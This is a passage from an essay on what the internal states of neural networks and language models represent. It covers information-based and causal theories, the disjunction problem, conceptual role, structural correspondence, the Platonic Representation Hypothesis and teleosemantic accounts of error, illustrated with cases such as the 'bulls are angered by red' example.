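The result doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(R;Z) also equals H(R) − H(R|Z) and can never exceed H(R), which is 0.99 bits here. A yes-or-no content reaches this maximum only if it matches R's firing in every case or in none. "Fox in daylight" never matches, so R carries 0.99 bits about that too, although on that reading R was wrong about every animal. We could exclude such readings by requiring a state to make its content more probable. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), some theorists define information this way. But "dog"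 and "dog or fox at dusk" both pass this test. When R fires, the probability of a dog rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and that of a dog or a fox at dusk rises from 55 to 100 per cent.

The category "dog or fox at dusk" may seem too odd for anything to mean, but what seems odd depends on what else one knows. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, repeat an example from the psychology of concepts. "Prime numbers or apples" seems a silly category until we learn that Wilma is a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm, and then it is a sensible list of things to talk to her about. A fox at dusk and a dog might likewise belong together for a network that responds to dim outlines with pointed ears. A rule favouring natural categories would also add something to the causal theory, since the causes are the same on either reading.

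Carrying information is also too common to be enough for representation. R carries exactly as much information about the dogs as the dogs carry about R, but the dogs don't represent R. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink that was available at the factory. People use the map to navigate the streets, and nobody would say it represents the ink.

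### Animal, light or pixels

A dog in front of a camera causes R indirectly. The dog reflects light, the light strikes a sensor, the sensor's readings become pixel values, and the pixels set off activity in the network's first layers. Landau and Keren point out that a causal theory has to explain why one link in such a chain, rather than another, is the content.

Choosing the most informative link never selects the animal over the pixels. After training, a classifier ordinarily responds to the same pixels in the same way every time, so the pixels determine whether R fires, and R carries the full 0.99 bits about them. R can carry no more than that about the animal, because each step in a chain can lose information about earlier steps but can't restore it. Whenever two different animals can produce the same image, the rule selects the pixels. This result is unwelcome because R would then mean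 only that the image is one of those that make R fire, and so could never be wrong.

With a language model, the causal chain from things to internal states also runs through what people write. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the suggestion that a model's states correlate with occurrences of the word "coconut", which in turn correlate with coconuts. He sees a significant hurdle in the fact that people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. The word "coconut" on a page is therefore poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

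### Learning periods and asymmetric dependence

On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition of information, a state carries the information that there is a dog only if the probability of a dog, given the state and some background conditions, is 1. R fails this test because the probability is only 0.91. A state also can't carry false information in this sense, so if representing were just carrying information, misrepresentation would be impossible. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of the period in which the system learns to use it. After that period, the state can misrepresent.

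Neural networks seem to suit this proposal, since their weights usually stop changing when training ends. Suppose the classifier trains on 100 dogs and 100 foxes, all in daylight, and by the end R fires for all the dogs and none of the foxes. Later, R fires for a fox at dusk. On Dretske's account, R came to mean "dog" during training and has now misrepresented the fox as a dog.

Fodor objected that this ignores what would have happened if a fox at dusk had turned up during training, when R would have fired as well. If information depends on what would happen, and not only on what did, R never carried the information that there was a dog. If it depends only on what did happen, R carried exactly 1 bit about "dog" at the end of training, but it also carried exactly 1 bit about "dog or fox at dusk", because every training photograph that fitted one description fitted the other. An engineer could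 add foxes at dusk to the training set and correct the network's response to them, but the same problem would remain for wolves in snow.

Fodor himself proposed that mistakes depend on correct uses but not the other way around, which he called asymmetric dependence. If dogs did not make R fire, foxes at dusk would not either, but dogs would still make R fire even if foxes at dusk did not. On his theory, R therefore means "dog", and firing for a fox at dusk is a mistake.

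The main difficulty is that dogs make R fire only by producing images with a certain look. If R stopped responding to that look, dogs would no longer set it off. But if every dog had its fur dyed and its ears taped down, R would still respond to the look in old photographs. By Fodor's own test, R then means the look rather than the animal, so it makes no error when it responds to a fox at dusk that has the look. Fodor replied that an animal can recognise dogs by an open-ended range of looks, so its response to dogs doesn't depend on any particular one. This is less convincing for an image classifier, because its input is a grid of fixed size and its weights determine a complete, though extremely long, list of the grids that make R fire.

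It is also unclear how to test the dependence. Deleting R stops it from responding both to dogs and to foxes at dusk, but retraining the network to ignore dogs in daylight may leave R still responding to foxes at dusk. Fodor's theory needs a reason to count only one of these changes, and the reason can't be that R means "dog", since that is what the theory is meant to explain.

Many philosophers, including Landau and Keren, respond to the disjunction problem by asking what a state's function is. Others have looked at how a system's internal states relate to one another.

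### Conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word gets its meaning mostly from its role among other concepts. Their example is a postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house or stamps that existed only online, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. People who know the word "stamp" have never thought about most of these things, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things it refers to can't determine its meaning. The stamps have roughly this in common: someone pays for one and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on its connections with "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

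On this view, a language model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters to get them delivered has learned part of what "stamp" means, although it has never seen one. Piantadosi and Hill think that text is a reasonable place to learn such connections because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produces. Because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, their view handles words such as "justice" better than causal theories do. The same is true of phrases such as "aphid-sized accordion", since no aphid-sized accordion has ever caused anyone to use the phrase.

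Error is also a problem for the view that a word's meaning is its role in inference. Suppose a model treats "stamps are free" as certain. If everything the model infers from "stamp" is part of the word's role, then the model has a different concept from ours, perhaps that of a free sticker that goes on letters, and its belief about those stickers is true. Any mistake about stamps could be reinterpreted in the same way as a truth about something else. Mistakes are possible only if some connections make up the word's meaning and the rest are just beliefs about stamps. The connections to payment, attachment and delivery are good candidates for the meaning, and they would make "stamps are free" false. But a network's weights have no labels separating definitions from beliefs.

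Human concepts have the same problem. Piantadosi and Hill say that when people discovered that water was H₂O, they enriched their concept of water and even revised what the word referred to. Someone who had earlier applied "water" to a different clear liquid was either already wrong, or right by the standards of the older concept. The answer depends on which connections were part of the word's meaning before the discovery.

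### Matching structures

A map represents a city because the distances between points on the paper correspond to the distances between places. Some philosophers think mental representation works similarly. Williams defines a structural correspondence as a way of pairing internal states with outside things so that relations among the states preserve a pattern of relations among the things, though the relations themselves can be different. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. Strong connections between cells thus correspond to short distances on the ground, and in some models of route-planning, a resting rat uses these connections to work out the quickest way to food.

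Researchers have found correspondences of this kind in language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Llama-2 and found that its activations for historical events were arranged roughly in order of date. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues placed 122 colour terms in thousands of simple sentences and recorded how three small language models represented each term. They compared these representations with a standard three-dimensional map of how colours look to people. According to Williams, the match was modest but statistically significant. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, even though the models had learned only from text.

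### The colour experiment

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a language model could use such a structure. They used 367 colour names, each paired with an RGB code, three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue light. The largest model they tested was GPT-3, now several generations out of date. Its prompt gave the codes and names of 63 colours: the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name colours outside that region, such as navy blue, given only their codes.

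The model might have memorised the codes, since tables of them are common on the web. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that each name went with the code of a different colour but the distances between the colours stayed the same. In another version, they paired names with codes at random, which destroyed the distances. They counted an answer as correct if any of the model's three most probable answers contained the right name or any part of it.

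| Pairing of names and codes | Distances between colours | GPT-3's top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | Preserved | 34% |
| Rotated | Preserved | 36% |
| Random | Destroyed | 13% |

GPT-3 did about as well with the rotated codes as with the true ones, and much worse with random pairings. Rotation should have ruined its answers if it had relied on memorised codes, so it apparently used what it had learned about how colour words relate to one another. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red", and this may be why even random pairings scored 13 per cent. But many of the model's mistakes were reasonable, such as "wine" for dark red, and its wrong answers were on average much closer to the right colour than random colour names would have been.

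The experiment also shows that structure alone does not settle which code a colour word goes with. GPT-3's knowledge of how colour words relate to one another fitted the true codes and the rotated codes equally well, so it was the 63 examples in the prompt that determined which code went with "navy blue".

### Many things with one structure

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had suggested that what we know about the physical world is its structure. Newman objected that any collection can have any structure, as long as there are enough things in it, because a relation can be just a list of pairs. For example, three activation vectors might be arranged so that the second is close to both of the others, but the first is far from the third. We can define a relation that holds between the Moon and a shoe and between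 the shoe and the number seven, but not between the Moon and the number seven. These three objects then have the same structure under that relation as the vectors have under closeness. So if all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know little more than how many things the world contains.

Counting only genuine relations, such as distance or similarity, and not lists of pairs rules out the shoe, but a structure can still fit two sensible assignments. Suppose a model arranges the years from 1900 to 2000 along a line in its activations, with equal gaps. The gaps match just as well if the point for 1900 stands for 2000, the point for 1901 stands for 1999, and so on. To say that the model has the years in the right order, one has to appeal to something besides the gaps, such as how the model answers when asked which of two events came first.

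The same problem arises for logical words, although they are the most plausible case of meaning by role. Suppose a network has two states, A and B, and an operation that gives A when both inputs are A and gives B otherwise. If A stands for true and B for false, the operation is "and", since it gives true only when both inputs are true. If A stands for false and B for true, the operation is "or", since it gives false only when both inputs are false. The network's internal relations are the same in both cases, so they don't settle which operation it is.

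Hilary Putnam extended the argument to whole languages. Suppose we reinterpret English by exchanging Paris and Warsaw throughout, changing what the predicates apply to along with what the names refer to. "Paris" now refers to Warsaw, and "is on the Seine" now applies to Warsaw and not to Paris. "Paris is on the Seine" is still true, "Warsaw is on the Seine" is still false, and every other sentence also keeps its truth value. The same is true for any other exchange of objects. So a complete list of which of a model's sentences are true would not settle what the words in them refer to.

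Most people find the exchanged reading perverse because "Paris" has nothing to do with Warsaw. That seems right, but it appeals to how people use the word or what caused them to use it, and neither is part of the structure. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not settle which of several things a state refers to, and suggest combining it with other conditions. A few causal links could attach the structure to the world, much as the 63 examples attached GPT-3's colour words to codes. This would exclude the shoe and probably Warsaw. But each link would need its own content, and the disjunction problem applies to that content. If R is one of the links, the whole structure might be about dogs or about things that look like dogs, since the similarities among breeds are much the same as the similarities among their looks.

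### When a structure would be wrong

Suppose a printer makes a map of Toronto with two streets in the wrong order. Cummins would treat it like the chess program's matrix. On his view, the map fits some other possible city perfectly, and the error lies in applying it to Toronto. The map's title makes its target obvious, but it is much less obvious what the target of an arrangement of colour words inside a language model would be.

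Abdou's models matched the map of human colour vision only modestly. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that colour similarity and the statistics of colour words may correspond only imperfectly. Suppose a model trained on text places "turquoise" closer to "olive" than the colours themselves are, perhaps because writers use the two words in more similar contexts than the colours would suggest. This placement is a mistake if the model represents colours, but it may be exactly right if the model represents how people use colour words.

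Williams thinks that such questions have answers, but that a correspondence can settle them only if the system exploits it. For that, the relations among the internal states must affect what the system does. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The system's success must also depend on how good the match is. Distances in a frog's brain activity could by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but a better match with the asteroids would not help the frog catch anything.

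There is some evidence that language models respond to relations among their activations. Williams describes an experiment in which Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) asked language models for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to their activations, after which they answered "Warsaw" rather than "Poland". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was about to output "China" or "Somalia", the output tended to shift towards "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". Often the vector made the capital more probable without changing the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

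The experiment doesn't show whether the models used a correspondence with real capitals or with patterns in text. These differ for some countries. Williams notes that "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". He suggests adjusting a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjusting them to match the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) have carried out part of such a test. When they pushed two models' activations for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, the models became much worse at saying which country a city was in. Pushing the activations towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. But they did not try the same thing with word statistics, so their results don't rule out an explanation based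 on patterns in text.

The test also requires a decision about what counts as good performance. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people will write next, since most people still write "Warsaw". Williams uses a model's training to decide which task it has. So on his account, we need a standard of success before we can say what the activations represent, although we don't need to know how often the model meets that standard.

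Yetman doubts that representation should depend on success at all. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she is still holding a map of Toronto. This seems right for paper maps, because their makers decided what they represent. If a network's states consistently led it the wrong way, it would be harder to say whether it was misreading an accurate map or using one with the directions reversed, because both descriptions would predict the same behaviour.

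### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Even if one structure can fit many things, it might help settle content if very different systems arrived at the same structure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, et al., 2024) argues that this is happening. As vision models and language models get larger, the similarities they represent between inputs increasingly match, even though one kind learns from pixels and the other from words. The paper suggests that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality.

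Researchers compare two models in this way by showing a set of pictures to a vision model and giving the captions to a language model. For each picture, they list the ten pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. They then count how many pictures on the first list have their captions on the second. If the models arrange their representations similarly, a picture of a beagle will be close to pictures of other dogs, and its caption will be close to the captions of those pictures.

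Landau and Keren object that such agreement can't show what the models represent. Suppose two classifiers each have a state that fires for dogs and for foxes at dusk. Their perfect agreement gives no reason to think either state means "dog" rather than "dog or fox at dusk". Both classifiers could be wrong about the foxes, if the states mean "dog", or right about every animal, if the states mean "dog or fox at dusk". Landau and Keren accept that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but they deny that it shows the models converging on reality itself.

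*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models share structure but calls the further claim about reality unmotivated. It points out that the theoretical argument of Huh and colleagues assumes that each kind of sensor pairs events in the world one-to-one with observations. Under this assumption, a fox at dusk could never produce the same image as a dog, so the argument would leave out one of the main ways a system can misrepresent what is in front of it.

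The extent of the convergence is also in doubt. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures of agreement rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities that two models assign to all pairs of inputs. For unrelated representations, the expected CKA score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in each representation and n is the number of inputs. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so they score higher by chance. Counting how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models is much safer. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, however large the models are.

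Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models should match, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and recalculated the final score. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that chance scores rarely exceed. They then set scores below the threshold to zero and rescaled the rest so that perfect agreement still scored 1. For example, if the threshold is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

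Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So the representations of more capable models do seem to match more closely in which things are neighbours, but there is little evidence that they match more closely in overall arrangement, or even in how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the hypothesis claims a very strong kind of match, while its evidence is neighbour overlap, a much weaker kind.

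Landau and Keren take the finding about chance agreement to show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but chance agreement and the disjunction problem seem to be different problems. Shuffling the captions shows how much agreement would arise if the models had nothing in common. It doesn't show what the remaining agreement is about, because rotating or reflecting a model's activations leaves each one with the same neighbours, as it did when Patel and Pavlick rotated the colours. Two models that learned from the same websites might both place "Sydney" where the capital of Australia should be. Their agreement would remain after correcting for chance, whether they were wrong about capitals or right about what people write.

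## Content from function: training history, use and intended purpose

A language model that gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia has made a mistake only if it was supposed to keep track of capitals. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that start from this idea. On these theories, a state's content depends on its function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

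Functions allow for error because a thing can have a function without performing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin. If damage stops Joe's gland from secreting any, it still has this function, so we say that something is wrong with it. According to most teleosemantic theories, an item's function is whatever earlier items of its kind did that helped the kind survive. People have pineal glands today because their ancestors' glands secreted melatonin, and damage to Joe's gland doesn't change that history. Saying that the gland is "supposed to" secrete melatonin is a claim about the past, not a moral judgement.

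This kind of history can often separate correct causes from mistaken ones. Suppose the training photographs for an image classifier include foxes at dusk, labelled "fox", and a state R fires for some of them as well as for dogs. R helps the classifier to give the right label when it fires for a dog, but leads to the wrong label when it fires for a fox. Only the dogs, then, help to explain why training kept R. Its function is therefore to respond to dogs, and it is in error whenever it fires for a fox. If the training photographs include no foxes at dusk, though, Fodor's objection to Dretske applies here too.

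### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan's theory emphasizes how representations are used. On her view, every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. The same rule gives every splash its content, so a splash tomorrow in another pond will mean danger there tomorrow, even if no beaver has ever splashed there before.

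Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, generalises the idea. Suppose a consumer, whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E, responds to a signal S with behaviour B. Then S represents C, the condition under which B will achieve E. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Here S is the call, B is looking up, E is survival and C is the presence of an eagle. Low-flying aeroplanes may also trigger the call, but looking up at an aeroplane doesn't save a monkey's life, so the call doesn't mean "eagle or aeroplane". The same analysis applies within a single animal, with the visual system as producer and the system that controls movement as consumer.

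Truth isn't one of these four terms. The theorist first works out what made the behaviour succeed, and only then calls that the truth condition. For example, a biologist can find out which upward glances saved monkeys without first deciding which calls were true. This partly answers Cummins's complaint that most theories must settle what counts as a correct application before they can identify content.

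Theorists still disagree about what a frog's visual signals mean. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. Its visual system is the producer, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue is the consumer. According to Millikan, the signal means that there is frog food in a certain place, because snapping has helped frogs only when they caught food. Papineau points out that catching a fly helps a frog only if the fly reaches its stomach, nutrients reach its blood, and the frog goes on to reproduce. By the same reasoning, then, the signal might mean "stomach filler" or even "reproduction enhancer". His answer is that each part of an animal has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. If a frog catches a fly but can't digest it, the fault lies in its gut, not its snapping mechanism. The specific function of that mechanism is to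 catch flying insects, so the signal means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

A similar worry is that Millikan's theory might imply that the signal means "uninfected food", since an infected fly does a frog no good. She replies that the visual system could have the function of signalling this only if it detected some sign of infection, which it doesn't.

The philosopher Karen Neander applies that kind of requirement more strictly. Natural selection can't have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, because the system has never responded to it. The system responds to small, dark, moving things, and on her theory that is what its signal means. It also responds to the light these things reflect, but she excludes the light because responding to it was only a means of responding to the things. She thinks these contents are the right ones for the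 science of vision, which explains how animals detect an object's visible surface before anything else about it.

Suppose we flick a speck of dirt past a healthy frog and it snaps. The frog's signal is false according to Millikan and Papineau, but true according to Neander. If we flick a small dark scrap of meat instead, the signal is false only on Papineau's account. Errors are rarer on Neander's account, but they include cases where a frog with damage to part of its brain snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. All three could agree about what the frog did and what its ancestors ate, and still disagree about which snaps were errors.

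### When most signals are false

Dretske's strict definition of information required a signal to guarantee the thing it carries information about. Millikan requires only that the signal and the thing occurred together often enough for the signal's consumers to benefit, which may be very rarely. Papineau imagines vervets so cautious that the vast majority of their eagle calls are false alarms. The calls can still benefit the monkeys because a false alarm wastes only a glance, while missing an eagle may be fatal.

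Let p be the share of calls that come when there is an eagle, b the benefit of looking up at a real eagle, and c the cost of looking up at nothing. Responding to the call pays on average if

pb > (1 − p)c

which is the same as p > c/(b + c). If escaping an eagle is worth 50 wasted glances, then p has to be greater than 1/51, or about 2 per cent. With 95 false alarms in every 100 calls, the monkeys would gain the equivalent of 250 glances and lose 95. The false alarms contribute nothing to this gain, so they don't help to explain why the monkeys still respond to the call. Its function is to warn of eagles, even though it usually fails. Papineau compares sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg, although fertilising an egg is what they are for.

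So on this theory, the content of a call doesn't depend on whether that call is true, or on whether most calls are. But it does depend on some calls having been true, because if p had always been 0, the response would never have been beneficial.

The successes may be long past. If eagles disappeared from Kenya tomorrow, the call would still mean "eagle", and every later call would be false. Some theorists count only recent selection, since an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight, as its ancestors' did. On their version, the call would eventually lose its meaning if the eagles never came back.

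A particular action can also succeed even though the belief behind it is false. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, believing it has water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way and drinks. Its belief was still false, because the belief's function was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

### Functions from learning

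Training adjusts a single set of weights in an artificial network, and the states that help reduce the loss tend to remain. Some teleosemantic theories count this as a source of functions, even though the network doesn't inherit its states from ancestors that survived. Millikan, Papineau and Dretske all allow functions that come from learning, and Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) makes learning central.

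Shea's account begins with an outcome that a system produces, such as an action or its result. The system must produce the outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature drops doesn't meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes only just meets it. Natural selection, learning, or a contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilised the outcome. Finally, the system must produce the outcome by means of internal parts that bear a useful relation to the environment, either by carrying information about it or by sharing its structure.

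An image classifier seems to meet all these conditions. It labels dogs of many breeds as "dog" in many kinds of light, training stabilised this behaviour, and the network produces it through states that correlate with dogs. Shea also doesn't require a clean division into producers and consumers, which helps because one layer of a network may feed several others. Some critics think his conditions are too easy to meet. His way of determining content is also close to Millikan's and Papineau's, so it may share their problem with contents that are too specific.

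### Swampman

If functions depend on history, two physically identical things can differ in content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson formed by an accidental collision of particles. Swampman talks as Davidson would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. On the standard teleosemantic theories, none of his states therefore has a function, so he has no beliefs, true or false.

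Many people find this hard to accept. Neander replies that Swampman's eyes also seem to be for seeing, although nothing ever selected them for it. In nature, anything so intricate results from a design process such as natural selection, so we have learned to attribute functions to whatever looks designed. The habit is reliable except in invented cases like this one. Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. Water has to be H₂O, but in 1700 it was natural to think otherwise. People may be making the same kind of mistake when they imagine that Swampman has beliefs.

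Papineau concedes more, saying that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, so it could be true even if a merely possible creature had content without a history. Critics answer that such a theory no longer explains what content is. Other philosophers avoid the problem by defining function without reference to history. Bence Nanay, for example, holds roughly that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to its owner's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions from the start, though this view of function has been controversial too.

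We can imagine the same accident with a neural network. A computer fills a file with random numbers, and by an astronomical coincidence they match the weights of a trained language model. Models run from the two files would give the same answers to every question, but on a historical theory only the trained model's states would have contents. Nobody will ever encounter such a file, and an ordinary copy of a model is not a Swampman, because whoever copied it was preserving something that training had produced. A more practical problem arises when an engineer downloads a set of weights without any record of how the developer trained them. On a historical theory, she could know every weight and activation and still not know what a state represents.

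### What training selects for

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word leads only to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same difficulty with vectors in place of symbols, which they call the Vector Grounding Problem. The internal states of a model that has only processed text may be about uranium, or only about the word "uranium".

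In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying it. They think text can meet the first condition because the people who write it deal with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, and a language model likewise receives information from people and passes it on.

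The second condition is harder to meet. As Grindrod points out, the model needs functions directed at things in the world, but pretraining seems to give it only the function of predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function. They argue that posttraining can also give it an ultimate function, a broader goal that it achieves by predicting tokens, because people rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true. On their view, training on these rankings gives the model the ultimate function of making factually correct statements, so it misrepresents when it makes a false one. They add that, like the cautious vervets, the model need not be accurate to have this function.

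A model's training history can give an internal state its content only if that state survived training because the information it carried made answers more accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière say so explicitly in a later essay. An improvement in the model's overall accuracy isn't enough, because training may have produced it by changing other states.

Raters also reward answers for being helpful and harmless, so they might reward a comforting falsehood. Papineau considers a similar case in people. Most healthy people overestimate their own social standing, and he supposes that this helps them by making them more enterprising. The belief would then have a function that it performs only when it is false. But he argues that it also has the ordinary function of guiding action. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for a $100 prize because she thinks she is popular will win only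 if she is right. A state in a language model could likewise have one function that falsehood serves and another that requires truth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument has surprising results for models that process images or control robots. CLIP, an early model, learned to match pictures with captions, but its training gave it no evident function concerning the things in the pictures. In the SayCan project, a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model gained no new content because the robot's successes and failures never changed its weights. By contrast, newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language and the robot's own movements together. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot bring about the right result in the world, as the frog's visual signal helps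 it catch flies.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that this comparison with animals fails for language models. Teleosemantics became credible as a theory of organisms that had to find food and escape predators, whereas training selects a language model for producing adequate language. The model's connection with the world comes from the human raters and is not its own. This objection may prove too much, because a pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher's corrections also depends on someone else's connection with the world, yet her beliefs are about uranium. However, the pupil has handled metals and rocks and can relate uranium to them, while a model that learns only from text has no such experience.

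Dretske's ocean bacteria are a closer comparison. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean also leads down to the low-oxygen mud where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This counts as an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Because the bacteria have no other way of finding the mud, their magnets can indicate it only by indicating north. Similarly, a text-only model can get information about uranium only through what people have written.

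Millikan would say that the bacteria survived because of the mud, not the north, just as a frog lives on flies rather than on the light from them. But the same test gives an awkward answer for pretraining, because pretraining rewards matching the next token whether or not the text is true.

### "Bulls are angered by red"

Bulls react to the movement of a bullfighter's cape, not to its colour. But many people believe that red angers bulls, and they write it often enough to make it a good prediction of text. Suppose a language model reads "Bulls are angered by" and enters an internal state that makes "red" the most probable next token. The resulting sentence is false if it has its English meaning. The state might represent something about bulls, about people or about words.

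*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that training doesn't give language models states about the world. It claims that a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, which are facts about which words appear together. On this account, the model's bull state means roughly that "red" tends to follow "Bulls are angered by", which is true, so the state is not in error.

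The paper argues that fine-tuning then redirects the model's states towards human beliefs, expressed in texts and in comments on the model's answers. The bull state would now mean roughly that people believe red angers bulls, which is also true. But whether it is true depends on whose beliefs matter. If the raters all grew up on cattle farms and marked the answer as wrong, a model that still produces it has failed to match their beliefs, although it matches what most people think. If nobody knew the truth about bulls, the state could not be wrong.

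Coelho Mollo and Millière's account gives a different result after fine-tuning. If the state has the function of carrying information about bulls, it wrongly represents bulls as angered by red. For models that have not been fine-tuned, they argue only tentatively for content about the world, and mainly in closed domains such as board games. The pretrained bull state therefore has at most content about text, and that content is correct.

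It isn't obvious how the state acquired the function of carrying information about bulls, because it has never helped the model say anything true about bulls and red. Millikan's beaver example suggests an answer. The state may belong to a family of states that the model uses for facts about animals, and others in that family have helped it say correctly that cows eat grass or that bats can fly. If one rule connects all of these states with the animals they concern, that rule also gives the bull state its content, even though the state is false. This explanation works less well if the model is wrong about a whole subject that has few connections with any other, because there would be no related successes from which to extend the rule. It also assumes that training rewarded those answers for being true, and not merely for being what the raters accepted.

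*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy conference, proposes ignoring training history altogether. ("Etiological" functions come from a thing's history.) The paper points out that AI systems are artefacts and that artefacts get functions from the people who make and use them. A system has what the paper calls a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict tokens.

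A system's parts get their functions from the function of the whole. If a system has the deployment function G, and a part contributes to G by doing F, then the part has the function of doing F. In a chatbot meant to answer factual questions, certain states contribute by carrying information about animals, so that is their function. The state for bulls then incorrectly represents bulls as angered by red.

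Hurshman (2024) argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from people's intentions, because engineers don't know what the parts do. The reply gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny plates and resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped by forming plates. According to the reply, forming plates was therefore the minerals' function. In the same way, a state in a network can have a function that no engineer has thought of.

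The analogy shows how a part could have an unknown function, but it doesn't settle which function a state has. The claim that the minerals help by forming plates has no serious rival. But the states behind a chatbot's answers about animals could help by carrying information about animals, or about what people write about animals, which is usually true. A defender of deployment functions could borrow Neander's distinction between means and ends. The company that deploys the chatbot wants facts about animals, and tracking what people write is only a means of getting them. So the company's purpose separates the means from the end, which pretraining doesn't do because matching the text is itself the goal there.

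| Account | Situation | What the bull state represents | Is it in error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for truth | Pretraining only | At most, which words come next | No |
| Training for truth | After fine-tuning for truth | That red angers bulls | Yes |
| Human beliefs | Pretraining only | Which words appear together | No |
| Human beliefs | After fine-tuning | That people believe red angers bulls | No, unless the relevant people know better |
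| Deployment | Chatbot for factual questions | That red angers bulls | Yes |
| Deployment | Phone keyboard that suggests words | Which word the user is likely to type | No |

### The same weights in another job

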